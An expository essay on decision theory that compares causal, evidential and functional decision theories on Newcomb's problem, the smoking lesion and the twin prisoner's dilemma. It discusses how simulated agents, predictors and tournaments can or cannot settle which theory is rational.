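# Simulations and tournaments as evidence about decision theories

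## What are decision theories, and why test them by simulation?

A decision theory is a rule that picks out the rational option under uncertainty, given what an agent believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The leading theories agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree about a small family of problems in which the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, often a prediction of that choice. Philosophers have mostly argued about these problems by describing a case and asking what it would be rational to do. Another way to compare the theories is to write agents as computer programs, run them through the same problems and see how much each one earns.

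The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these problems in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing, and it has since gone away. The agent knows all this.

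| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A programmer on the web forum LessWrong wrote a simulation of Newcomb's problem, and it favoured taking one box. The programmer then worried that they had built the answer into the code, but could not see how to write a simulation that would favour taking both boxes. Letting the player depart from the prediction made the predictor less accurate, and the problem requires an accurate predictor. Whether this worry is serious depends on what the rival decision theories are and what people hope to learn by simulating them.

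### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking box B alone is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever q is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a second argument, which goes back to Nozick. A friend who has seen inside box B would advise taking both boxes whether it is full or empty, and an agent who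 knows what a better-informed friend would say seems to have no excuse for doing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Each act is strong evidence about the prediction, so the probability of finding the million differs between the two acts. With a 99% predictor, taking box B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B, which is appealing because people who do so nearly always get the million.

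The predictor need not be nearly that accurate. Suppose it is right with probability p whichever act the agent performs. One-boxing then has the higher conditional value when p × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis showed that, in general, the two ways of reasoning give different recommendations once the estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With these payoffs the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss.

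Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) much more recently. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which we expect to give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. An FDT agent who considers taking both boxes therefore supposes that the predictor's model of her reached the same conclusion, and that box B is probably empty. FDT gives the same figures as EDT and also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. EDT counts any correlation between act and outcome, while FDT counts this one because the predictor has modelled the reasoning that leads to the act.

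### Two more problems

The smoking lesion problem separates FDT from EDT. In this imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does not cause it. CDT recommends smoking to an agent who enjoys it, since abstaining cannot prevent cancer. EDT seems to recommend abstaining. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a version with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking adds 1 unit of value and cancer subtracts 10, while the agent's probability of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she does not. The conditional expected values are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Like CDT, FDT recommends smoking, because a lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning.

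Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. An agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence that her risk of cancer is higher. Smoking then doesn't raise her probability of cancer any further, so EDT recommends smoking too. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence can also lead to a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone drawn to EDT by that problem.

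In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the two choices are unrelated, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defection. They disagree when the other player is a twin who reasons exactly as the agent does. Suppose each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. CDT still recommends defection, because the agent's choice has no effect on the twin's, while EDT and FDT recommend cooperation.

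| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | box B only | box B only |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain (smoke, on the tickle defence) | smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

The sums of money in the twins' game are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued that the two are the same problem, since each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice stands in for the prediction. He also remarked that the best way to predict someone is to build a replica, put it in a replica of the situation and watch what it does, and that a pattern of bits in a computer might serve as the replica. Predicting a human being this way is still a thought experiment, but predicting a program this way is routine, because the predictor can run the program's code before the program chooses. Researchers can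 therefore build Newcomb-like environments, in which rewards depend on a prediction or copy of the agent as well as on what the agent does.

### Case verdicts and their conflicts

The usual way to decide which theory is right is to consult case verdicts, which are judgements, mostly intuitive, about which option is rational in a described case. If a theory recommends something that seems plainly irrational, that counts against it, much as an observation counts against a hypothesis. Andow (2020), in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, explains that there is a dispute about whether philosophers actually treat intuitions as evidence in this way.

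Decision theorists often argue from intuitions about particular cases. In one case by the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would rather live with psychopaths than die. Causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend pressing it, which strikes many people as absurd. According to *Push the Button*, many philosophers accept that intuitions like this justify changing or dropping CDT. The article defends CDT by arguing that anyone who trusts the intuition must accept an untenable pattern of preferences in another case. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that philosophers have given untutored intuition too much weight in such cases.

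The method is weaker because people give different verdicts. Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Wolpert and Benford (2010) repeat this observation in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* and trace the two answers to different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are related. People still disagree after half a century of argument. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put the problem to philosophers around the world. Of the 1,071 who felt familiar enough with it to respond, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 31% favouring one box, 39% favouring both, and 31% giving some other answer.

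Asking the general public does not break the tie. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments with a game-show version of the problem. In the first, 84 of 99 participants chose the equivalent of one box. In the second, 61 of 92 chose the equivalent of both. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine used information gathered before the show, quizzed participants on the outcomes in which the machine was wrong as well as those in which it was right, and recruited through a different website. In each experiment they also excluded about 70% of recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Even so, such a large swing suggests that most people have no settled view on Newcomb's problem for a theory to match.

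One person's verdicts can also conflict. *How to not do decision theory backwards* describes equally strong intuitions that one should smoke in the smoking lesion and that one should cooperate with a copy of oneself. The apparent reason to smoke is that one should not choose an act merely because it would be good news, but cooperating with a copy seems to be choosing an act for that reason. FDT fits both verdicts, but the essay expresses wariness about adopting it on those grounds. FDT involves thinking of oneself as an algorithm, and a view of what an agent is should come before a verdict about what to choose. On this account, a verdict can point towards reasons, but those reasons must be convincing without it.

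### What a program can and cannot report

A computed score is attractive because two people who disagree about what is rational can run the same code and get the same numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares already argue partly by scoring agents. They imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and measure her by "utility achieved", the value she could expect on average if she faced each problem repeatedly. The agent who does best takes one box and smokes, a combination that FDT recommends but CDT and the standard form of EDT do not. The philosopher Preston Greene has proposed a "success-first" approach, which, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, would rank decision theories by how effectively they bring about what is of ultimate value. The scores for two simple problems are easy to work out by hand. A simulation becomes useful when many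 agents interact, or when they change their behaviour as they go.

Experimenters have done this in four ways. The simplest is to code a single problem, with one function for the agent and another for the predictor, as the LessWrong programmer did. Some researchers instead let the agent's behaviour develop through learning or evolution. A learning program repeats the problem and gradually comes to favour acts that have had high payoffs, while in an evolutionary simulation the agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants. In a tournament, contestants submit programs, and the organiser runs them against one another and ranks them by total score. More recently, researchers have posed decision problems in ordinary language to trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, and recorded what the models choose and how they explain it. In these experiments, the models may simply give answers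 without receiving any payoffs.

One reply to the LessWrong programmer pointed out that anyone can write a simulation in which an agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, but it is unclear how the simulation could "support" one choice over the other. A simulation's output shows what each agent earned, whereas a decision theory is a claim about which option is rational, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. Getting from the earnings to that claim takes a further premise, roughly that the rational choice is the one whose takers end up with the most. Defenders of CDT reject that premise, holding that one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them better options. *How to not do decision theory backwards* raises the more general doubt that asking which theory performs best cannot settle a dispute that is partly about what performing well under uncertainty means.

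The result of a simulation depends partly on which problems the experimenter includes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that CDT gets higher average utility than EDT in some well-known problems and lower in others. An experimenter who runs only Newcomb's problem will report a win for EDT, and one who runs only the smoking lesion, with an EDT agent that abstains, will report a win for CDT, even though neither has made a mistake in the code. More generally, the choice of environment, opponents or measure of success may determine which theory wins before the simulation is run.

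## What happens when Newcomb's problem is written as a program?

Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines of code:

```
play(agent):
    guess = predict(agent)
    if guess is "one box":   box_B = 1,000,000
    otherwise:               box_B = 0
    act = agent.choose()
    if act is "one box":     return box_B
    otherwise:               return box_B + 1,000
```

The program fills box B before the agent chooses, so the choice cannot change the contents. Nearly all the difficulty is in the function `predict`. In the simplest version, each agent has a fixed disposition to take one box or both, and `predict` reads that disposition but returns the wrong answer 1% of the time.

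### One data set, two comparisons

Suppose the program runs 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and the predictor errs at exactly the expected rate. The predictor then fills box B for 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers.

| Contents of box B | One-boxers | Each receives | Two-boxers | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 10 | $0 | 990 | $1,000 |
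| Average payoff | | $990,000 | | $11,000 |

One-boxers earn ninety times as much as two-boxers on average. But two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers among agents with a full box, and also among agents with an empty box. One-boxers have the higher average because 99% of them have a full box, compared with 1% of two-boxers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

One-boxers still have the higher average with a much less accurate predictor, as long as its accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold at which EDT begins to favour taking one box. At exactly 50.05%, with 10,000 agents in each group, the one-boxers have 5,005 full boxes and the two-boxers have 4,995. The averages are then equal, because the one-boxers' ten extra full boxes are worth $10 million, the same as the two-boxers' 10,000 extra payments of $1,000.

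The program can be changed so that a coin toss decides which act each agent performs after the contents of box B are set. Half of the 2,000 boxes are full, so on average half the agents in each new group get a full box. The expected payoff is now $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. In a real run with groups of this size, luck would typically shift the gap by about $22,000, so detecting the $1,000 difference reliably would take millions of agents. It is easier to run every agent twice with the same contents, once with each act. Taking both boxes then earns exactly $1,000 more every time.

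The same simulated world therefore supports both sides. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) get the same two pairs of figures by calculation in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. For a predictor with a 1% error rate, the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing are $990,000 and $11,000, while the causal values are $500,000 and $501,000.

The coin toss also explains the LessWrong programmer's trouble. After the toss, the predictor's guesses match the agents' acts only half the time, so a one-boxer can object that the program no longer contains Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can answer that experimenters assign treatments at random when they want to separate an effect from a correlation. The code doesn't show which comparison we should use to judge a decision theory.

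### Ways to code the predictor

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions that a real or simulated set-up must meet. Two matter most to a programmer. First, the predictor must fill the boxes before the agent deliberates, leaving her ample time to think afterwards. Second, nothing she knows, including what she knows about her own thoughts, should change her probability that the prediction is right, given the act she chooses. If this second condition fails, she may be able to work out what is in the box before she acts, and EDT may no longer recommend one-boxing.

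The crudest predictor reads the agent's actual choice. The programmer moves `agent.choose()` to the top of the program, then fills the box according to the result, with a 1% error rate. The average payoffs are still $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but the choice now causes the box's contents, so CDT also recommends taking one box. Average payoffs therefore cannot distinguish a program that implements Newcomb's problem from one that simply rewards taking one box.

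A predictor can instead run a copy of the agent before the agent chooses, which is easy to do with software. If the agent uses random numbers, the copy has to use the same ones. If the copy draws its own, an agent that takes one box with probability 0.8 will make the same choice as its copy only 68% of the time.

An agent who knows about the copying may wonder whether she is the copy, and Neal argues that CDT then recommends one box. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and, either way, cares about what the original receives. If she is the original, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the copy, it gains the original $1,000,000. On average, taking one box gains $499,500, so CDT and EDT agree. The argument assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious, and Neal doubts that anyone could simulate every human being accurately. A short program with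 no beliefs about being a copy will not reason this way, so the programmer has to decide whether to give it such beliefs.

Neal considers a predictor that runs three copies of the agent, each with its own random numbers so they can choose differently, and predicts the majority choice. The agent's best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it counts against the idea that an agent and her copies must make a single shared choice.

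Predictors can also use past choices. If the prediction is always the agent's last choice, taking one box in this round puts the million in the box for the next round. A CDT agent who will play again then has an ordinary causal reason to take one box. This also complicates experiments with programs that learn over many rounds. Neal avoids the problem by having each person play only once, with a predictor that relies on other people's choices.

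Finally, the predictor might read the agent's stated intention. An agent who knows this can announce that she will take one box and then take both. CDT recommends doing so, because the announcement affects the contents and the later act does not. Even if she is honest, she can infer from her announcement what is probably in the box, so the information condition fails and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Of these designs, only a hidden copy and a record of other people's choices can keep the original conditions, and only if the agent's own knowledge does not violate them.

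### A predictor that someone could build

Neal's main example is a predictor that sorts people by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy. It only requires that the groups differ in how often they take one box, so it needs no futuristic technology.

In one worked case, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses the majority choice in a person's group, it correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Both rates become about 77% if it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. One-boxers then average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000.

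Within each group, however, the prediction is unrelated to the individual's choice. Everyone in the smaller group has a full box, so its two-boxers get $1,001,000 and its one-boxers get $1,000,000. In the larger group, two-boxers average $140,000 and one-boxers $139,000. One-boxers do better overall because 73% of them come from the smaller group, compared with about 11% of two-boxers. This is the same reversal as in the first data set, but this time there is a mechanism that produces it.

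The predictor would have to learn how each group behaves when the money is real. Neal proposes a method in which the experimenter first deceives a sample of people by claiming that the predictor has a particular accuracy, then records their choices. If those choices would not allow that accuracy, the experimenter tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until the predictor can achieve the claimed accuracy. The experimenter can then give later participants a true figure.

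A little evidence suggests that this could work. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after several dozen prisoner's dilemma questions, and told them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people's answers.

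The information condition is harder to meet. In a story that Neal takes from other philosophers, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can tell before choosing that the opaque box is empty. A participant who has no idea which category she is in should expect exactly the advertised accuracy. Partial knowledge can change that estimate. Suppose there are two categories, the advertised accuracy is 70%, and she knows that she is in the category with 20% of the population but not how people in either category choose. On Neal's assumptions, she should expect the predictor to be about 63% accurate in her own case. Real people also know a great deal about themselves that no predictor has recorded, and Neal regards this as the biggest threat to a valid experiment.

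Neal concludes that when the predictor uses categories, the rational choice is to take both boxes. The argument includes an "impersonal" version, in which everyone in a population gets the same prediction. Box B is full for everyone if most would take one box, and empty otherwise. Suppose participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A typical participant who finds herself taking one box should be 80% confident that most people do the same, so EDT recommends one box. But since box B has the same contents for everyone, the two-boxers in any such population get $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

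The result of simulating the impersonal problem depends on how many populations the simulation includes. In a single town, two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers. Pooling the results from two towns of equal size, one with 80% one-boxers and the other with 20%, reverses the ranking without changing any agent's behaviour. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in the town where the boxes are full.

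Neal finally argues that a participant who knew exactly how her choice came to be correlated with the prediction would take both boxes, whatever the details were, so she should take both without knowing them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this kind of argument because learning the details changes what an act is evidence for, so it can be reasonable to choose differently before and after. Neal's models do not settle that disagreement, but they weaken the complaint that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. They also pose a problem for FDT, which may recommend taking both boxes and ending up poorer on average, as CDT does, because a predictor that uses categories has no model of the agent's reasoning. FDT would recommend one box only if the earlier participants, whose choices the predictor recorded, count as running the same decision procedure as the agent.

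### From a theory to an agent

The agents so far have had fixed dispositions. To write one that follows CDT or EDT, a programmer must also supply beliefs. Let s be the contents of the box, a an act and u(s, a) the payoff. The two theories then assign these values:

- EDT: the sum over s of P(s | a) × u(s, a)
- CDT: the sum over s of P(s) × u(s, a)

EDT uses the probability of each state given the act, while CDT uses the same probability of each state for both acts. Suppose each agent receives the record of the first 2,000 plays. The EDT agent averages the payoffs separately for players who took one box and players who took both, gets $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box. The CDT agent sees that the opaque box was full in half of the plays, applies that figure to both acts, gets $500,000 and $501,000, and takes both. She has to know that the acts did not affect the box's contents, which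 cannot be learned from the payoffs alone.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish the data that each theory requires. EDT needs only observations of similar agents facing the problem. For CDT, an experimenter could assign acts at random and record the results, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignments. The original run provides the first kind of data, and the coin-toss run provides the second.

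Bayesian networks are a convenient way to write such beliefs down. In these diagrams each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of probabilities that depends on its direct causes. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) uses them to code a relative of the smoking lesion problem, in which a parasite, toxoplasma, makes people adore cats and also harms their health. The EDT agent uses the network unchanged. She adores cats only if the pleasure is greater than the size of the harm multiplied by how much more probable the harm is for people who adore cats than for people who don't. The CDT agent first deletes the arrows that lead into her own decision. The probability of harm is then the same for both acts, so she adores cats however strong the correlation is.

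Altair also shows how much the programmer has to provide. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an EDT agent cannot decide until the programmer gives it explicit probabilities for whatever might influence both players. In a note, Altair accepts that what counts as a "correct" result depends partly on intuition.

MacDermott and colleagues add a second layer to the network. Each variable gets an extra node, its mechanism, that fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from that policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to what kind of agent it faces. The theories then differ in what they do to one shared diagram:

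| Theory | Operation on the diagram | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | treat the act as an observation and update on it | one box |
| CDT | set the act from outside, cutting its link to the policy | both boxes |
| FDT | set the policy from outside, ignoring anything observed | one box |

People can still disagree about the diagram. When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program with the same source code, setting her policy could mean changing only her own compiled copy, or changing what the source code produces wherever it runs, including in the other program. The game's code doesn't determine which meaning is right. MacDermott and colleagues use the second for FDT, and as a result the FDT agent cooperates.

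Everitt and colleagues found another way in which CDT's recommendations depend on the modeller. Their models separate a hidden state, such as the contents of the box, from random events that happen later. A modeller can remove the hidden state and treat all the uncertainty as later chance without changing any probability that an observer could measure. EDT's recommendations stay the same, but CDT's change to match the one-step form of EDT, so a CDT agent using the model without the hidden state would take one box. They say that the modeller has to decide where to put the uncertainty, and that they know of no general principle for doing so. To understand what a "CDT agent" is in a simulation, a reader therefore has to look at the causal model its programmer gave it.

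### Agents that make several choices

The standard definitions of CDT and EDT cover only one choice, but most simulations involve more than one. When Everitt and colleagues extended the definitions to sequences of choices, they found one natural extension of CDT and two of EDT. In *action-evidential* theory, an agent updates her beliefs on the act she is about to perform, while in *policy-evidential* theory she updates on everything she would do from now on, including in situations that may never arise. CDT does not split this way because a CDT agent treats her acts as interventions and learns nothing about the hidden state from planning them.

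The difference shows up in a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. She can pay a doctor 4 units for a cure, or she can stay away and perhaps meet a kitten. Infection is worth −10 units, petting the kitten is worth 1, and infected people are more likely to pet it. Both EDT agents would refuse to pet the kitten, but they disagree about the doctor. For the action-evidential agent, staying away is worth about −4.3, so she pays. The policy-evidential agent counts her plan not to pet as evidence that she is healthy, which raises the value of staying away to about −3.5, so she doesn't pay. Any experiment with more than one step therefore needs to specify which kind of EDT agent it uses.

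In one extension of Newcomb's problem by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The CDT agent buys it if she can sign before the prediction is made. The contract makes one-boxing the better choice for her, which changes the prediction, so she gets $700,000 instead of the $501,000 she would otherwise expect. Both EDT agents decline because they expect $990,000 without the contract.

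In another version, the agent may look inside box B before choosing. The CDT agent is indifferent. The EDT agents refuse to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents, and they value looking and then taking both at no more than $501,000. This bears on an argument by Neal, who supposes that an EDT agent in a smoking lesion case would pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer, which seems a waste of money. In the one-step toxoplasmosis problem of Everitt and colleagues, leaving the kitten alone is worth −2, while learning the truth and then petting it would be worth −4 even if the test were free. The agent would therefore refuse the test, unless wanting it is itself good news. Refusing free information hardly makes EDT look better, but it is a different objection from Neal's.

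Everitt and colleagues wrote code that calculates what each of the three theories recommends, but it does not play the games out. They openly assume that the winning choice is the one that gets the most utility. By that standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the kitten problem.

### Agents that notice their own inclinations

EDT fails in the kitten case only if the agent has no better evidence about the parasite than her own act. According to the tickle defence, she does have better evidence, and a small data set shows how the defence works. Suppose that half of 1,000 people have a lesion that always causes cancer. Of the 500 people with the lesion, 400 crave cigarettes, compared with 100 of the 500 without it. In both groups, half of those with the craving smoke, for reasons unrelated to the lesion, and nobody else smokes. Smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts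 10.

If the agent's records show only who smoked and who became ill, she will find cancer in 80% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is then worth −7 and abstaining −4, so she abstains. If the records also show who had a craving, and she observes that she has one, she will find that 80% of people with a craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is still worth −7, but abstaining is now worth −8, so she smokes instead of abstaining. An agent without a craving could not do this calculation, because nobody without a craving smoked in the records. Everitt and colleagues avoid such gaps by requiring every act to have a nonzero probability in the model.

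Some philosophers have tried to extend the defence to every problem of this kind. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the attempt to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Eells argued that whatever makes a rational person choose an act must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are (knowledge called a "metatickle"), she learns nothing more about the act's causes from the act itself. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does.

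One objection is that a common cause might affect how people reason instead of what they want. Neal imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts about the lesion, but people with the lesion are more likely to use a decision rule that permits smoking. People with the lesion have no distinctive craving to notice. Eells replied that rational people all use the same rule, so a lesion could not affect which one they use. Neal answers that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people must be making mistakes about decision theory, whichever side is right.

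Another objection is that Eells and Jeffrey said too little about how an agent comes to know her final beliefs. Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a loop, much like one in a program. The agent starts with some probability of taking one box. That probability is evidence about what is in the box, so she revises her estimate of the contents. The revision can change how good each act looks, which changes the probability that she will choose it. She repeats this until there is nothing left to learn. Skyrms showed that, even on Eells's and Jeffrey's own assumptions, this process does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger drops one assumption that all three shared and finds plausible models in which the two theories agree more widely. The two theories still conflict when a decision maker expects "not to be fully effective as an agent".

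An EDT agent's choice depends largely on which variables she can read. If `predict` uses a stored inclination that she can inspect, her act gives her no further information about the opaque box, and she takes both boxes. If `predict` runs her whole decision procedure, she cannot know its output until she has finished deciding. Ahmed makes the same point about two prisoners who deliberate in the same way, neither of whom can learn the conclusion without completing the reasoning. An EDT agent whose whole procedure is run has no tickle to observe, and she takes one box.

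## Does a simulation score acts, decision theories or kinds of agent?

In most programs that implement Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box end up much richer than agents who take both. One-boxers have long used this as an argument against CDT. The argument is named after the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). A CDT agent who wants only money can foresee that people who choose as she does will end up much poorer than people who ignore her theory. If a decision theory should help people get what they want, this looks like a failure of CDT.

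### How two-boxers reply

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early version of CDT in 1978, replied that if a good predictor rewards people for a predicted irrational choice, irrational people will be rich, but that doesn't make their choice rational. Lewis agreed, and added that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT replaces the box with a bank account. On Friday a psychologist predicts whether the agent will accept a $1,000 bill that he will offer her on Monday. He deposits $1,000,000 in her account that day if he predicts that she will refuse, and nothing if he predicts that she will accept, so refusing on Monday cannot put money in the account.

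Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the predictor rewards a prediction of one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. Two-boxers can call this a reward for an irrational choice only if they have already shown on other grounds that one-boxing is irrational. Greene thinks they should accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers, too, must admit that a predictor can make irrational people rich. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, the agent expects a million from taking one box and an empty opaque box from taking both, so EDT recommends taking one box, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the irrational choice is taking both boxes leads to the same kind of contradiction.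 The problem is therefore impossible, and nobody can reward violations of EDT in this way except by surprise. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently treat their riches as evidence of rationality and two-boxers can consistently refuse to.

If an experimenter tries to settle the dispute with a simulation that ranks acts by the average earnings of the agents who perform them, they are using EDT's own standard. EDT will then win as long as the agents have accurate beliefs and the same evidence.

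### Making opportunities equal

Making both boxes transparent turns the taunt against EDT. The agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since she already knows the contents and taking both gets her an extra $1,000. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind will usually find the million in the other box.

If each agent makes the same choice whatever she sees, the payoffs from the earlier simulation of 2,000 agents stay the same. One-boxers are still richer overall, and two-boxers still do better both among agents with a full box and among agents with an empty one. The only change is that each agent knows which of those groups she is in, so EDT now evaluates her options by the averages within her group instead of the overall averages.

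Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, who once took a transparent box with a million dollars in it but left the $1,000 beside it. Fred got richer than Erica, yet Erica thinks he chose badly. Erica answers that Fred had different evidence, so he faced a different choice. Chloe makes a similar complaint about Erica's own riches, because Erica usually has more money in front of her than Chloe does. Gallow credits this reply to Lewis and Joyce.

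Their predictor is right 90% of the time. Gallow's formulas give four long-run averages, depending on what the agent does and whose boxes she opens.

| | Boxes filled for a one-boxer | Boxes filled for a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree on all four payoffs but compare them differently. Erica compares her expected $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe insists on comparing people whose boxes have the same contents, and in that comparison two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whether the opaque box is full or empty.

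Chloe's measure has a problem in another game, where it rates either choice as worse than the alternative. A predictor with 80% accuracy hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. Someone who always chooses the black door averages $20, but the white door would have averaged $80 in the same rounds. The figures are reversed for someone who always chooses white.

Chloe responds by scoring policies instead of acts. Choosing each door half the time passes her new test, because the money is then behind each door half the time and no other policy would do better in those rounds. Erica objects that if the predictor can foresee which door the player will finally pick, this policy earns only $20 on average, not the $50 Chloe's formula gives. Chloe eventually proposes that people show their rationality in the wealth they create over the long run, not in the wealth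 they end up with. Even if everyone agreed to equalise opportunities, they would still have to agree on how to do it.

### Elga's electrical outlets

The excuse that two-boxers missed a prize through no fault of their own is harder to accept from someone who keeps hurting himself. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about such a person. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, works in a building where each electrical outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether that person will touch it, and sets itself accordingly.

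| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch it | a shock | a pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | a slightly worse shock, delivered remotely | nothing |

Touching the outlet is better in both columns, so Causey touches every outlet in the corridor and gets a shock each time. Children and first-year students walk past unharmed. Nobody has ever heard the melody. When a visitor asks why Causey keeps doing it, the professor says it reduces the number of shocks.

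A causal decision theorist can still defend Causey, who only ever had a choice between two shocks and always took the milder one. Elga lists further replies. One is that it would be sensible for Causey to become the sort of person who leaves outlets alone, or to work elsewhere, but failing to do so is a separate mistake. Another is that the outlets look ordinary, so readers may be judging Causey as if they were ordinary. An opponent can answer that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who touch one get shocked and others don't, and the same is true of these outlets.

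The play then turns to Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT and wants to spare the visitor pain. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would give the visitor a shock today. If it predicted that she would hold back, it made sure the visitor received 20 shocks that week. Evidentia doesn't know what happened. On her evidence, the visitor will have had about one shock in total if she fires her stun gun, and about 20 if she doesn't, so she prepares to fire. When the visitor offers to tell her what happened last week, she covers her ears. Either answer would persuade her not to fire, and she now regards not firing as evidence that the visitor received the 20 shocks.

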